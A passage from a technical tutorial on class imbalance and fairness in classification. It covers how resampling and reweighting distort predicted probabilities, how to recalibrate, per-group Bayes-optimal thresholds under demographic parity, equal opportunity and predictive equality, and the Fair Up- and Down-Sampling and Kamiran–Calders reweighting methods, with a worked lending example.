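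Deletion is more useful when each example has its own cost. Zadrozny, Langford and Abe recommend rejection sampling, which goes through the data once and keeps each example with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight. The lender would keep every repayer and each defaulter with probability 1/2, which leaves about 220 rows. The remaining rows are an independent sample from the reweighted population, without duplicates, so any ordinary learning algorithm can use them. But a few very large weights can cause most of the data to be discarded. If the bank's largest transaction is $1,000, a legitimate $10 purchase has a weight of 20.20 against a maximum of 1,020, and the bank keeps only 2% of such purchases. Drawing several samples, training a classifier on each and averaging the classifiers remedies this. If the lender draws ten samples, the chance that a given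 defaulter appears in none of them is 1 in 1,024.

Discarding data can occasionally improve a model's ranking. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues point out that removing negatives pushes low probabilities further apart. In the example, the gap between the bottom and middle bands grows from 0.20 to 0.24, while the gap between the middle and top shrinks from 0.40 to 0.32. A smaller training set also makes the estimates noisier, so ranking improves only where the gap grows by more than the noise does. This is most likely for cases with low probabilities. In a simulation with 5% positives, they found that about 89% of test cases met this condition when they fully balanced the classes. Among those cases, the rank correlation between estimated and true probabilities rose from 0.30 to 0.75. But far fewer cases met the condition when positives made up 25% of the data, and a lender can't check it in advance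 because it depends on the true probabilities and on how noisy the learner is.

Maloof compared copying rooftops, deleting other images and moving the threshold on the rooftop images. With naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, the three methods gave almost identical curves of true positive rate against false positive rate. With C5.0, a decision-tree program, the curves were similar but further apart. The methods therefore offer much the same choice of trade-offs, but a given k may not produce the point on the curve that Theorem 1 predicts, and some learners hardly respond to class proportions at all.

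### Calibration after resampling

A model that is well calibrated on resampled data is badly calibrated on the original population. The lender's new score for the middle band is 0.57, but only 40% of those applicants repay. This does no harm if the lender only needs a decision and uses the matching threshold, but the score is misleading if someone reads it as a probability, for example to set an interest rate or to tell a patient their risk.

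The errors can be very large when positives are rare. The review *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* describes a suicide model whose developers gave a weight of 124/125 to people who died by suicide and 1/125 to everyone else. With those weights, a person whose true risk is 0.8% would get a score of about 50%.

Undoing the distortion is simple in principle. If s is the score and k the factor applied to the negatives, the original probability is

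p = ks / (ks + 1 − s).

For the middle band, this correction turns 4/7 back into 0.4. It only adds ln k to every applicant's log-odds, so their ranking doesn't change. Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues (2024) tested a correction of this kind in simulations and on stroke trial data in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*. The corrected models were generally much better calibrated than the uncorrected ones and ranked patients equally well.

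The formula removes only the distortion that resampling caused, and leaves in place any errors the model made on the resampled data. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, measured the effect of these errors by simulating models with known faults. In one set of simulations, the average true probability was about 0.02. The formula left no error for a model that was perfect on its undersampled training data, but for one that pushed its scores towards 0 and 1, the typical error after correction was 0.057, nearly three times the average probability.

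The alternative is to learn the correction from data with the original class proportions. Platt scaling, a popular method, fits a logistic regression with the model's score as the only input. Phelps and colleagues proved that it can't correctly adjust even a perfect model after undersampling, because undersampling shifts the log-odds by a constant, while Platt scaling treats the log-odds as a linear function of the raw score. Using the log-odds of the score as the input solves this, and with a million rows for calibration it cut the typical error for the perfect model from 0.0031 to 0.0003. For models with unknown faults, Phelps and colleagues recommend fitting a flexible curve to the log-odds instead of a straight line, which reduced the error of 0.057 to 0.001.

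Learning a correction requires outcome data, and the correction may only undo the damage from resampling. *External validation of machine learning models for predicting prehospital delay* tested models that predict whether stroke patients will reach hospital late. Its measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A logistic regression trained with SMOTE scored 0.180 at a second hospital. Recalibrating it on that hospital's outcomes improved the score to 0.123, but the same kind of model trained without SMOTE scored 0.122 without recalibration.

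### Evidence from clinical models

Medical researchers often balance their data because the outcomes they predict are rare. Andersen and colleagues retrained models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, using the original data and versions in which the classes were made equal by random copying, random deletion or SMOTE. They tested every model on data with the original proportions. Balancing hardly changed how well the models ranked patients. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, fell by 0.002 with copying, 0.004 with deletion (not statistically significant) and 0.01 with SMOTE. The median Brier score got worse by between 0.029 and 0.080, depending on the method.

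Much of this damage is predictable from Theorem 2. For a model that is accurate on balanced data, the correction to its log-odds should be ln(b/(1 − b)), where b is the original base rate. Andersen and colleagues report a calibration intercept for each model, which estimates the correction it needs:

| Outcome and model | Base rate | Predicted | Copying | Deletion | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
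| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.05 |
| Survival with sepsis, gradient boosting | 92.6% | 2.53 | 2.53 | 2.54 | 2.54 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −1.71 | −1.83 | −1.47 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.27 | −3.42 | −1.81 |

The sepsis figure is positive because the model predicts survival, which is the common class, so balancing made it underestimate the probability of survival. SMOTE departs furthest from the prediction in the last two rows, as expected, since it changes the features as well as the class proportions. It also changed the calibration slope, which should be 1 and which pure label shift would not change. For self-reported diabetes, the slope was 0.98 after deletion and 0.62 after SMOTE, meaning that the SMOTE model's scores were too extreme as well as too high.

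The prediction fails for some models even without SMOTE. For deaths in intensive care within 48 hours, the predicted intercept is −3.03. Gradient boosting had an intercept of −3.16 after deletion, close to the prediction, but −0.91 after copying. In the data on cardiovascular death, the model trained on the original data already had an intercept of −3.30, and copying left it at −3.29. This model's training procedure probably already weighted the classes equally, in which case the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of resampling.

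Carriero and colleagues had found the same pattern in simulations with 18 combinations of sample size, base rate and number of predictors. When 2% of patients had the event, the median Brier score for logistic regression was 0.02 on the original data, 0.16 with copying and 0.19 with deletion. Predicting zero risk for everyone would also have scored 0.02. Adding a constant to the log-odds, fitted on the test data, removed most of the difference between models but did not correct the calibration slopes. In a few cases, mainly with random forests and support vector machines, models trained on resampled data and then adjusted this way did slightly better than models trained on the original data.

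Researchers who balance their data usually want to catch more of the rare cases, which they can also do by lowering the threshold. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) found in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* that, for logistic regression, lowering the threshold gave much the same trade-off between detecting cases and avoiding false alarms as balancing the data, without distorting the predicted probabilities.

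Only one model in Andersen and colleagues' study ranked patients noticeably better after resampling. It was a random forest that predicted low blood sugar from 3.7 million measurements, of which 1.85% were positive. Deleting negatives raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.88 to 0.91, the sort of gain that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' analysis allows for when positives are rare. But the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends more on how many of the highest-scoring cases are truly positive, fell from 0.22 to 0.19, and the Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118.

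## From a fairness constraint to group thresholds

A fairness constraint applies to the rates of whole groups, so a lender cannot consider each applicant in isolation. For example, whether it can refuse another woman depends on how many men it accepts. The best rule still uses thresholds, but usually a different one for each group.

### Disparity as a sum over applicants

When the lender can see the applicant's group, the formula for the error rate becomes

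R(f) = E[η_A(X)] + E[f(X, A)(1 − 2η_A(X))].

As before, each acceptance adds its own amount, whatever the lender decides about everyone else, but f(x, a) may now also be a probability between 0 and 1, if the lender draws lots. Zeng and colleagues call a disparity measure linear if it has the same structure, meaning that

Dis(f) = E[f(X, A)·w(X, A)]

for some weight w that does not depend on f. Disparity here is group 1's rate minus group 0's.

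The weights follow from the definitions of the rates. Let p_a be the share of all applicants who belong to group a, p_a1 the share who belong to it and would repay, and p_a0 the share who belong to it and would default. For demographic parity, an acceptance in group 1 has weight 1/p_1, because the group's acceptance rate is the number accepted divided by the group's size. An acceptance in group 0 has weight −1/p_0. For equal opportunity, an acceptance counts only if the applicant would repay, which has probability η_a(x), and the denominator is p_a1. Predictive equality replaces η_a(x) with 1 − η_a(x) and p_a1 with p_a0.

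In practice, linearity means that if the lender tosses a coin to choose between two rules, the resulting error rate and disparity are each halfway between those of the two rules.

### One threshold per group

Suppose the lender minimises R(f) + t·Dis(f), where t is a price on disparity. Apart from a constant, this sum is E[f(X, A)(1 − 2η_A(X) + t·w(X, A))]. The lender should accept exactly those applicants for whom the bracket is negative, so the rule is to accept when

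η_a(x) > 1/2 + (t/2)·w(x, a).

For equal opportunity and predictive equality, η_a(x) appears on both sides, but only as a linear term, so solving for it gives one threshold per group:

| Constraint | Weight w(x, a), plus for group 1, minus for group 0 | Threshold in group 1 | Threshold in group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | ±1/p_a | 1/2 + t/(2p_1) | 1/2 − t/(2p_0) |
| Equal opportunity | ±η_a(x)/p_a1 | p_11/(2p_11 − t) | p_01/(2p_01 + t) |
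| Predictive equality | ±(1 − η_a(x))/p_a0 | (p_10 + t)/(2p_10 + t) | (p_00 − t)/(2p_00 − t) |

A positive t raises group 1's threshold and lowers group 0's, as needed when group 1 has the higher rate. If group 0 has the higher rate, t is negative.

Let f_t be the rule above for some positive t. No rule g with equal or lower disparity makes fewer errors. Because f_t minimises the sum, R(g) + t·Dis(g) ≥ R(f_t) + t·Dis(f_t). Rearranging gives R(g) ≥ R(f_t) + t·(Dis(f_t) − Dis(g)), and the last term is not negative. By Theorem 4.2 of Zeng and colleagues (2026), for every permitted disparity δ there is also a t that makes f_t the fair Bayes-optimal classifier.

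The same reasoning underlies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result that identifies the statistical test that detects a real effect as often as possible for a given limit on the rate of false alarms. This test declares an effect when the probability of the observation if the effect is real, divided by its probability if it is not, exceeds a threshold. In the lender's problem, the gain in accuracy from accepting an applicant, 2η_a(x) − 1, takes the place of detection, and w takes the place of false alarms.

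Corbett-Davies and colleagues had already proved, by a different argument, that thresholds are optimal under predictive equality. Suppose a lender accepts some applicants who are unlikely to repay and refuses others in the same group who are more likely to. Each loan to an applicant who is less likely to repay adds more to the group's false positive rate. The lender can therefore replace these applicants with a larger number of those more likely to repay, keep the false positive rate the same, and collect more repayments.

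Under demographic parity, the smaller group's threshold moves further from 1/2. If group 0 makes up 10% of applicants, its threshold moves nine times as far as group 1's. In *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Group Fairness*, Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022) explain that this preserves accuracy, because changing decisions in a large group causes more errors. With three or more groups, each group's threshold is 1/2 + t_a/(2p_a), where p_a is the group's share of applicants and the t_a add up to zero, so the average threshold, weighted by group size, stays at 1/2.

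The argument also works when the two kinds of error have different costs. Minimising R_c(f) + t·Dis(f) gives the rule η_a(x) > c + t·w(x, a). When c = 1/2, R_c is half the error rate, so this is the earlier rule with t half as large.

### Two groups of 100 applicants

Suppose each group has 100 applicants:

| Group | Top band | Middle band | Bottom band | Would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 people at 0.8 | 20 people at 0.6 | 40 people at 0.2 | 52 |
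| 0 | 20 people at 0.8 | 20 people at 0.4 | 60 people at 0.2 | 36 |

With a threshold of 1/2 for everyone, the lender accepts 60 people in group 1 and 20 in group 0. It should expect 24 errors in each group, or 48 among the 200 people. With t = 0.2, the thresholds for demographic parity are 0.7 for group 1 and 0.3 for group 0. The lender then refuses the middle band of group 1 and accepts the middle band of group 0, so it accepts 40 people in each group. This changes 40 decisions in total, and each change adds 0.2 expected errors, which brings the total to 56.

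The other constraints lead to different thresholds:

| Constraint | t | Threshold in group 1 | Threshold in group 0 | Accepted in group 1 | Accepted in group 0 | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 60 | 20 | 48 |
| Predictive equality | 0.12 | 0.6 (tie) | 0.385 | 50 | 40 | 54 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.09 | 0.605 | 0.4 (tie) | 40 | 35.4 | 55.1 |
| Demographic parity | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 40 | 40 | 56 |
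| Equalized odds | 0.245 and −0.183 | 0.8 (tie) | 0.4 (tie) | 35.5 | 29.1 | 56.5 |

In a tie, a whole band lies exactly on the threshold, and the lender accepts only some of its members, chosen by lot. Group 0's true positive rate would be 67% if the lender accepted everyone in the group's middle band and 44% if it accepted no one in it, compared with 62% in group 1. To satisfy equal opportunity, the lender has to accept each person in that band with probability 10/13, which makes the two rates equal. Ties have probability zero when class probabilities vary continuously, but they are common with coarse scores, such as the ten-level scores from COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending.

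Equalized odds imposes two conditions, so it needs two Lagrange multipliers, one for the gap in true positive rates and one for the gap in false positive rates. The combined rule is still linear in η_a(x). But if one group's scores predict repayment better than the other's at every threshold, a single threshold per group can match both rates exactly only by accepting everyone or no one. Hardt and colleagues showed that the lender must otherwise randomise between two thresholds in the better-predicted group.

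Corollary 4.3 in the 2024 version of Zeng and colleagues' paper omits a factor of 2 from the thresholds for demographic parity. It prints them as 1/2 ± t/p_a, although the corollary's own definition of t uses 1/2 ± t/(2p_a). With t = 0.2, the printed thresholds would be 0.9 and 0.1, so the lender would refuse everyone in group 1, accept everyone in group 0 and make 116 errors. The theorem, the 2022 report and *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) all include the 2. The printed formula would be correct if t were a penalty added to the cost-sensitive risk with c = 1/2.

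### Searching for t

There is generally no formula for t, but t is easy to find. The disparity of f_t never increases as t rises, and the error rate never falls as t moves away from zero in either direction. The lender therefore wants the t closest to zero that brings the disparity within δ.

Bisection finds this value by repeatedly halving an interval. For demographic parity, Sharma and colleagues prove that it is enough to search between zero and the larger group's share of the population, which is 0.5 in the example. The midpoint, 0.25, gives thresholds of 0.75 and 0.25 and no disparity, so the lender tries a smaller value. At 0.125 there is still no disparity, but at 0.0625 the disparity returns to 0.4. Further steps converge on 0.1. The pseudocode published by Zeng and colleagues mistakenly computes the midpoint as half the difference between the endpoints instead of half their sum,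 and it also moves the wrong endpoint when the disparity is too high.

In the example, every t between 0.1 and 0.3 gives the same decisions, because no applicant has a class probability between the corresponding thresholds. At t = 0.1, both middle bands are tied, and the lender can reach any disparity from 0 to 0.4 by choosing how many people to accept from each. For a disparity of 0.1, it could refuse all of group 1's middle band and accept half of group 0's, or accept half of group 1's and all of group 0's. Either choice leads to 54 errors. *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024) notes that the best decisions on the boundary are generally not unique.

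### The trade-off curve

Let T(δ) be the lowest error rate the lender can achieve with a disparity of at most δ. In the example, T falls in a straight line from 28% at δ = 0 to 24% at δ = 0.4, so reducing the disparity by one percentage point raises the minimum error rate by 0.1 percentage points. This ratio of 0.1 is the value of t at which both middle bands are tied. In general, t is the steepness of the curve at the chosen δ.

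The curve gets steeper, or at least no flatter, as δ approaches zero, because the lender first makes the changes that add the fewest errors per unit of disparity removed. Suppose group 0's middle band had a class probability of 0.3. Refusing group 1's middle band would reduce the disparity from 0.4 to 0.2 and add four errors. Accepting group 0's middle band would remove the remaining 0.2 and add eight errors. Linearity guarantees this shape, because a lottery between two rules on the curve has an error rate and a disparity on the straight line between them, so the best rule at that disparity can't have a higher error rate than the line.

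Zeng and colleagues calculated the curve for a simulated population in which they knew the true probabilities. Reducing the gap in true positive rates from 0.3 to 0.2 lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. Going from 0.2 to 0.1 lowered it by another 0.8 points, and removing the last 0.1 lowered it by another 1.4. In that population, allowing a small disparity would avoid much of the accuracy loss that comes with exact equality.

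For real populations, Sharma and colleagues estimate the curve from each person's class probability and group, without using the features. In one simulated and two real datasets, their estimate of the lowest possible error was below the errors of three existing fairness algorithms. If the class probabilities are good, such an estimate helps to separate the accuracy that any classifier must lose to satisfy the constraint from the further accuracy that a particular algorithm loses.

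### Measures that do not lead to useful thresholds

*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* shows that accuracy parity, which requires equal error rates across groups, is also linear. A threshold of 1/2 already gives each group its lowest possible error rate, so moving the thresholds can equalise the rates only by adding mistakes in the group the lender predicts better. In the example, both groups already have an error rate of 24%.

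Predictive parity requires that the people the lender accepts repay at the same rate in each group. This rate, the positive predictive value, is the number of accepted repayers divided by the number accepted. Both numbers depend on the classifier, so the rate isn't a linear function of it. For example, accepting only the top band of group 1 gives a repayment rate of 80%, and accepting the whole group gives 52%. Choosing between these two policies by coin toss would accept 70 people on average, of whom 42 would repay. That is a rate of 60%, while the midpoint of the two policies' rates is 66%.

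The earlier proof therefore fails, but group thresholds can still be optimal. *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022) proves that they are if, among the applicants the lender would accept without a fairness constraint, every group's repayment rate is at least as high as the highest overall repayment rate of any group. In the two-group example, the rates among accepted applicants are 73% and 80%, and the overall rates are 52% and 36%, so the condition holds. It always holds if no group's overall repayment rate exceeds c, which is likely for a lender with a threshold of 0.82.

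When the condition fails, the best rule may refuse the strongest applicants in a group. Suppose a majority group has 100 people with a 0.9 probability of repaying, 200 at 0.6 and 600 at 0.2, and a minority group has 20 people at 0.9 and 20 at 0.7. With a threshold of 1/2, 70% of accepted majority applicants and 80% of accepted minority applicants repay. No threshold can bring the minority's rate below 80%, even if the lender accepts the whole group, so equalizing the rates with thresholds means refusing 150 of the majority applicants at 0.6, which adds 30 errors. Without thresholds, the lender can instead refuse the 20 minority applicants at 0.9 and accept the 20 at 0.7. Both rates are then 70%, with only 16 extra errors.

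*Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2022) finds the same pattern. If the target repayment rate is below a group's overall rate, accepting the most people in that group means accepting everyone whose class probability is *below* some threshold. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng regard this as unfair within the minority group and advise using a different fairness measure when their condition fails.

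### What a group's threshold means

A threshold of 0.7 is best for a lender who considers a false positive 7/3 times as costly as a false negative. In group 0, where the threshold is 0.3, the ratio is 3/7. The lender may therefore seem to weigh the same mistake differently depending on the applicant's group.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues model pretrial detention by assuming that the benefit of preventing a violent crime and the cost of detaining someone are the same for every defendant. They argue that the best policy is then a single risk threshold. Under race-specific thresholds, a court would release some people of one race while detaining lower-risk people of another.

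They estimated the effect of each constraint using 3,377 defendants in Broward County, holding the share detained at 30%:

| Constraint | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Predictive equality | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

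Under the single threshold, 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants were detained. Among those not later arrested for a violent crime, the figures were 32% and 14%. Corbett-Davies and colleagues answer that these gaps do not reveal a double standard. A group's detention rate depends on what share of its members are above the threshold. Two groups can therefore have very different rates under the same threshold, just as a threshold of 1/2 accepts 60 people in group 1 and 20 in group 0. They add that economists who study discrimination out of prejudice identify it with thresholds that differ by race.

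*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) makes a similar case about diabetes screening, which it assumes is worthwhile for anyone whose risk is above 1.5%. That threshold selects 76% of White patients, 88% of Black patients, 90% of Hispanic patients and 93% of Asian patients. Screening every group at the overall rate of about 85% would include some White patients who don't need screening and miss some patients in the other groups who do, so members of every group would be worse off. This argument is most convincing in medicine, where the decision is meant to benefit the patient. A bank, however, makes lending decisions for its own profit, and an applicant it refuses may have wanted the loan even at a high risk of default.

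One reply is that the ratio 7/3 results from the constraint and does not express a judgement about people. The lender's objective counts every error equally in both groups, and the ratio appears only because of the added term t·Dis(f). Sharma and colleagues accordingly describe t as the dual parameter of the constraint, the standard term in optimisation for the weight on a constraint. The lender starts with a requirement on acceptance rates and the ratio follows from it, whereas a lender that valued errors differently by group would start with the ratio and derive the acceptance rates. If the lender allowed a disparity of 0.4, both thresholds would return to 1/2, even though its opinion of the people in each group had not changed.

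This reply explains where the number comes from but doesn't justify the constraint. Under demographic parity the lender still makes 80 loans, but it expects 56 repayments instead of 60, because it refuses 20 people with a 60% chance of repaying and accepts 20 with a 40% chance. A lender who actually valued errors differently by group would make the same decisions. The refused applicants are owed a reason for the constraint that can't be derived from the mathematics.

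Another reply is that the assumption of equal costs may be wrong. If a refusal does more harm in one group, perhaps because its members have fewer other lenders, different thresholds can be right even without a fairness constraint. Corbett-Davies and colleagues say that their results extend to costs that vary between people, but they keep costs equal because individual costs are hard to estimate. Their measure of benefit also leaves out long-term and systemic effects.

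The case for a single threshold is weakest when the labels are biased. Suppose the records list a fifth of group 0's repayers as defaulters. A person in group 0 with a recorded class probability of 0.4 then has a true probability of 0.5. To require a true probability of at least 1/2 from everyone, the lender needs a threshold of 0.4 on the recorded probabilities in group 0 and 0.5 in group 1. Using a threshold of 1/2 for both groups would mean requiring a true probability of 0.625 from group 0. The same problem could affect the Broward County results, which use arrests to measure violent crime. If the police were more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, the recorded risk would be too high for Black defendants, and a single threshold would be stricter on them.

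When labels are biased, a fairness constraint can still produce the wrong thresholds. In this example the correct thresholds are 0.5 and 0.4, but demographic parity led to 0.7 and 0.3. The right correction depends on the size and direction of the labelling error, which the lender has to establish from other evidence. Equal opportunity is less sensitive to this error. If the mislabelled repayers are a random fifth of group 0's repayers, the correctly labelled ones are also a random sample, so their acceptance rate is still an unbiased estimate of the group's true positive rate.

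A single threshold can also hide deliberate discrimination, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues themselves show. For example, an official who detains anyone with a risk score above 30% might want to release all white defendants. In both races, 20% of defendants would reoffend. The official uses prior arrests to sort Black defendants into groups with risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores prior arrests for white defendants and scores them all at 20%. The scores are calibrated for both races and the threshold is the same, but the official detains only Black defendants.

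## Resampling and reweighting by group and label

Elkan's theorem shows how to replace one threshold with one adjustment of the training data. A fairness constraint usually gives each group its own threshold, so the lender has to make a separate adjustment for each group.

### The theorem and its proof

Reweighting multiplies the frequency of positives in each group a by 1 − H_a and the frequency of negatives by H_a, where H_a is the threshold the lender wants for that group. It then rescales all the frequencies so that they add up to 1. Zeng and colleagues prove (Theorem 5.1 of their 2024 version) that the most accurate classifier for this new population, with no fairness constraint, is the fair Bayes-optimal classifier for the original one.

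The proof takes Elkan's argument one group at a time. With p_a1 and p_a0 for the shares of all applicants who belong to group a and would repay or default, Bayes' rule gives

η_a(x)/(1 − η_a(x)) = (p_a1/p_a0) · [P(x | A = a, Y = 1)/P(x | A = a, Y = 0)].

The new weights multiply the first factor by (1 − H_a)/H_a and do not change the second. The most accurate classifier for the new population accepts applicants whose new odds are above 1. This is equivalent to accepting those whose old odds are above H_a/(1 − H_a), or those with η_a(x) > H_a. If the thresholds H_a come from the formulas for a fairness constraint, this rule is the fair Bayes-optimal one.

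As in Elkan's theorem, the second factor stays fixed only under label shift. Here the condition applies within each group, and the size of the shift may differ between groups. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study this kind of shift when it occurs in the world, for example when a disease becomes more common in only one group.

The theorem is stated slightly too broadly, for every value of t, the penalty on disparity. The proof works only for values between zero and the one that removes the disparity. In the example with two groups of 100, t = 0.35 gives thresholds of 0.85 and 0.15. The lender then refuses all of group 1 and accepts all of group 0, as with the misprinted thresholds. The unconstrained rule has a smaller gap between the groups and makes fewer errors.

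### The two groups of 100

For demographic parity with t = 0.2, the thresholds are 0.7 in group 1 and 0.3 in group 0. Repayers therefore get a weight of 0.3 in group 1 and 0.7 in group 0, and defaulters get 0.7 and 0.3. Only the two middle bands change sides:

| Band | Repayers | Defaulters | Probability | Weighted repayers | Weighted defaulters | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, middle | 12 | 8 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 0.39 |
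| Group 0, middle | 8 | 12 | 0.4 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 0.61 |

The new probabilities are 0.63 and 0.90 in the top bands and 0.10 and 0.37 in the bottom bands. A program that minimises errors on these data accepts group 1's top band and group 0's top two bands, which is 40 people from each group.

The new scores are not comparable between groups. Someone in group 0 with a 40% chance of repaying scores higher than someone in group 1 with a 60% chance. Converting the scores back to probabilities requires a factor k of 7/3 in group 1 and 3/7 in group 0.

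The theorem fixes the ratio of the two weights within a group, but not the size of one group relative to the other. Any relative size gives the same rule if the model can treat the groups separately. A model that can't do so has to compromise between the groups, and then their sizes matter. One choice makes the weighted error rate equal to R(f) + t·Dis(f), apart from a constant, for every classifier f. It also gives simple recipes:

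| Constraint | t | Group 1 repayers | Group 1 defaulters | Group 0 repayers | Group 0 defaulters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 52 | 48 | 36 | 64 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.09 | 34 | 48 | 54 | 64 |
| Predictive equality | 0.12 | 52 | 72 | 36 | 40 |
| Demographic parity | 0.2 | 31.2 | 67.2 | 50.4 | 38.4 |

For equal opportunity, the lender removes 18 repayers from group 1 and adds 18 to group 0, where 18 is t times the total (0.09 × 200). The number of defaulters in each group stays the same. For predictive equality, the lender adds 24 defaulters to group 1 and removes 24 from group 0. Demographic parity changes all four cells.

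The equal opportunity row also shows that resampling can't set the acceptance rate for people exactly on a threshold. Group 0's middle band is in this position, and the fair rule accepts each person in it with probability 10/13. In the resampled data that band contains 12 repayers and 12 defaulters, so accepting and refusing produce equally many errors, and the data provide no basis for accepting ten out of thirteen. Zeng and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that class probabilities vary continuously.

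### Fair Up- and Down-Sampling

The theorem requires a value of t, which the lender doesn't know in advance. Fair Up- and Down-Sampling, the algorithm that Zeng and colleagues build on the theorem, finds it by trial. It first trains on the original data and stops if the disparity is already within the permitted δ. Otherwise it repeats these steps:

1. Compute the group thresholds for the current t from the counts of each group and label, and from the thresholds the share that each cell should have.
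2. Draw a training set of about the original size with those shares, repeating rows in some cells and discarding rows in others.
3. Train a classifier on this set by any method.
4. Apply the classifier to the original rows and measure the disparity.
5. Choose the next t by bisection.

Suppose the lender searches between 0 and 0.5. At t = 0.25, the algorithm draws 28 repayers and 78 defaulters from group 1, and 58 repayers and 34 defaulters from group 0. The resulting classifier has no disparity, so the algorithm tries t = 0.125. It now draws 40 repayers and 62 defaulters from group 1, and 46 repayers and 50 defaulters from group 0, and trains a second classifier. Finding t to within 0.001 takes nine such classifiers, in addition to the one trained on the original data. A lender who does the same search by moving a model's thresholds trains only one model.

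For large models, Zeng and colleagues suggest adjusting t during training. In their experiments with neural networks, they trained for a quarter of the planned passes through the data, then updated t fifteen times over the remaining passes, each time continuing from the current network.

The search relies on the disparity falling as t rises. This holds for the optimal rules, but classifiers trained on different random samples can also differ by chance, which can send the search in the wrong direction. When t changes, the algorithm therefore keeps its current sample and adds or removes only as many rows as each cell needs. In simulations, this gave more stable results and a better trade-off than drawing a fresh sample each time. If the training program accepts weights, the lender can avoid sampling noise by weighting the rows instead of resampling them.

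Step 4 has to use the original rows because resampling changes acceptance rates. Asiaee and Aryan write a group's acceptance rate as

acceptance rate = π_a·TPR_a + (1 − π_a)·FPR_a,

where π_a is the share of positives in the group, and TPR_a and FPR_a are its true and false positive rates. Label shift inside the group changes π_a but neither of the other two. The rule that accepts 40 people in each group has an acceptance rate of 31% in group 1 and 49% in group 0 on the reweighted data, so a search that measured disparity there would reject the correct answer. For equal opportunity either dataset would do, since true positive rates are the same in both.

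The published description of the algorithm needs some correction. Its formula for the estimated disparity divides by group size twice. If one group is 90% of applicants, the other is 10%, and the lender accepts 40% of each, the formula gives 0.4/0.9 − 0.4/0.1, or about −3.6, instead of 0. For demographic parity, the estimate should be the difference between the two acceptance rates. The missing factor of 2 in the thresholds is harmless, because the search settles on a t half as large. The range of t also needs care, because the search starts with t anywhere between 0 and 1. For a group that makes up 10% of applicants, a t above 0.1 can push the threshold below 0, which would give that group's defaulters a negative weight. An implementation should use a threshold of 0 in that case and discard all of the group's defaulters.

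### Kamiran–Calders weights

An older and much more widely used scheme needs no search. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give every example in group a with label y the weight

P(a)·P(y) / P(a, y).

The weight for each combination of group and label is the share of the data it would have if group and label were independent, divided by the share it actually has. The paper's example has ten job applicants, in which four of the five men and two of the five women were successful. Successful women get a weight of 0.5 × 0.6/0.2 = 1.5, unsuccessful women 0.67, successful men 0.75 and the one unsuccessful man 2. After weighting, each sex has three successes and two failures. The weights preserve the size of each group and the overall share of positives. Unlike another method in the paper, weighting doesn't change any labels.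 The AIF360 toolkit includes the scheme under its original name, reweighing.

Kamiran and Calders reasoned that a classifier trained on data without discrimination is likely to make predictions with less of it. They did not claim that the predictions would satisfy demographic parity. Since the weights depend only on group and label, the proof of Theorem 5.1 can be run backwards to find the thresholds they imply. Dividing the weight of group a's negatives by the weight of its positives gives

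H_a/(1 − H_a) = [π_a/(1 − π_a)] · [(1 − π)/π],

where π is the share of positives in the whole population. In logarithms, the log-odds of the group's threshold equal the group's log-odds of a positive label minus the population's.

In the two-group example, 52% of group 1, 36% of group 0 and 44% of all applicants would repay, which gives odds of 1.083, 0.5625 and 0.786. Dividing each group's odds by the overall odds gives threshold odds of 1.379 for group 1 and 0.716 for group 0, or probability thresholds of about 0.580 and 0.417. Group 1's middle band, at 0.6, is still above its threshold, and group 0's middle band, at 0.4, is still below its own, so no decision changes. The lender still accepts 60 people in group 1 and 20 in group 0, although group and label are now independent in the training data.

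The formula contains only shares of positives. It ignores how many applicants are close to a threshold, and therefore how far the thresholds would have to move to close the gap. When the groups' shares of positives do not differ much, the implied thresholds are close to the optimal ones for demographic parity at the price

t ≈ p_1·p_0·(π_1 − π_0) / (2π(1 − π)).

Here that is 0.08, and the lender needs at least 0.1 to change any decision. The weights therefore produce a rule near the trade-off curve, but the lender cannot choose which part of the curve it is near.

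The derivation assumes that the model takes each applicant's group as an input. Kamiran and Calders preferred models that use the group only in training, and for those models, reweighting the training data is not equivalent to setting one threshold per group.

### Why balanced data do not give balanced decisions

*Through the Data Management Lens* (2021), a comparison of fair classification methods, states the scheme's assumption that if predictions approximate the true labels reasonably well, and the labels are independent of the group in training, then the predictions should also be independent of the group. This can fail even when the predictions are perfect. Suppose the features revealed exactly who would repay, so that every class probability was 0 or 1. Every threshold strictly between 0 and 1 and every set of positive weights would then give the same decisions, and the classifier would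 accept 52% of group 1 and 36% of group 0. In general, the better the features predict the label, the fewer people lie near the threshold and the fewer decisions reweighting can change.

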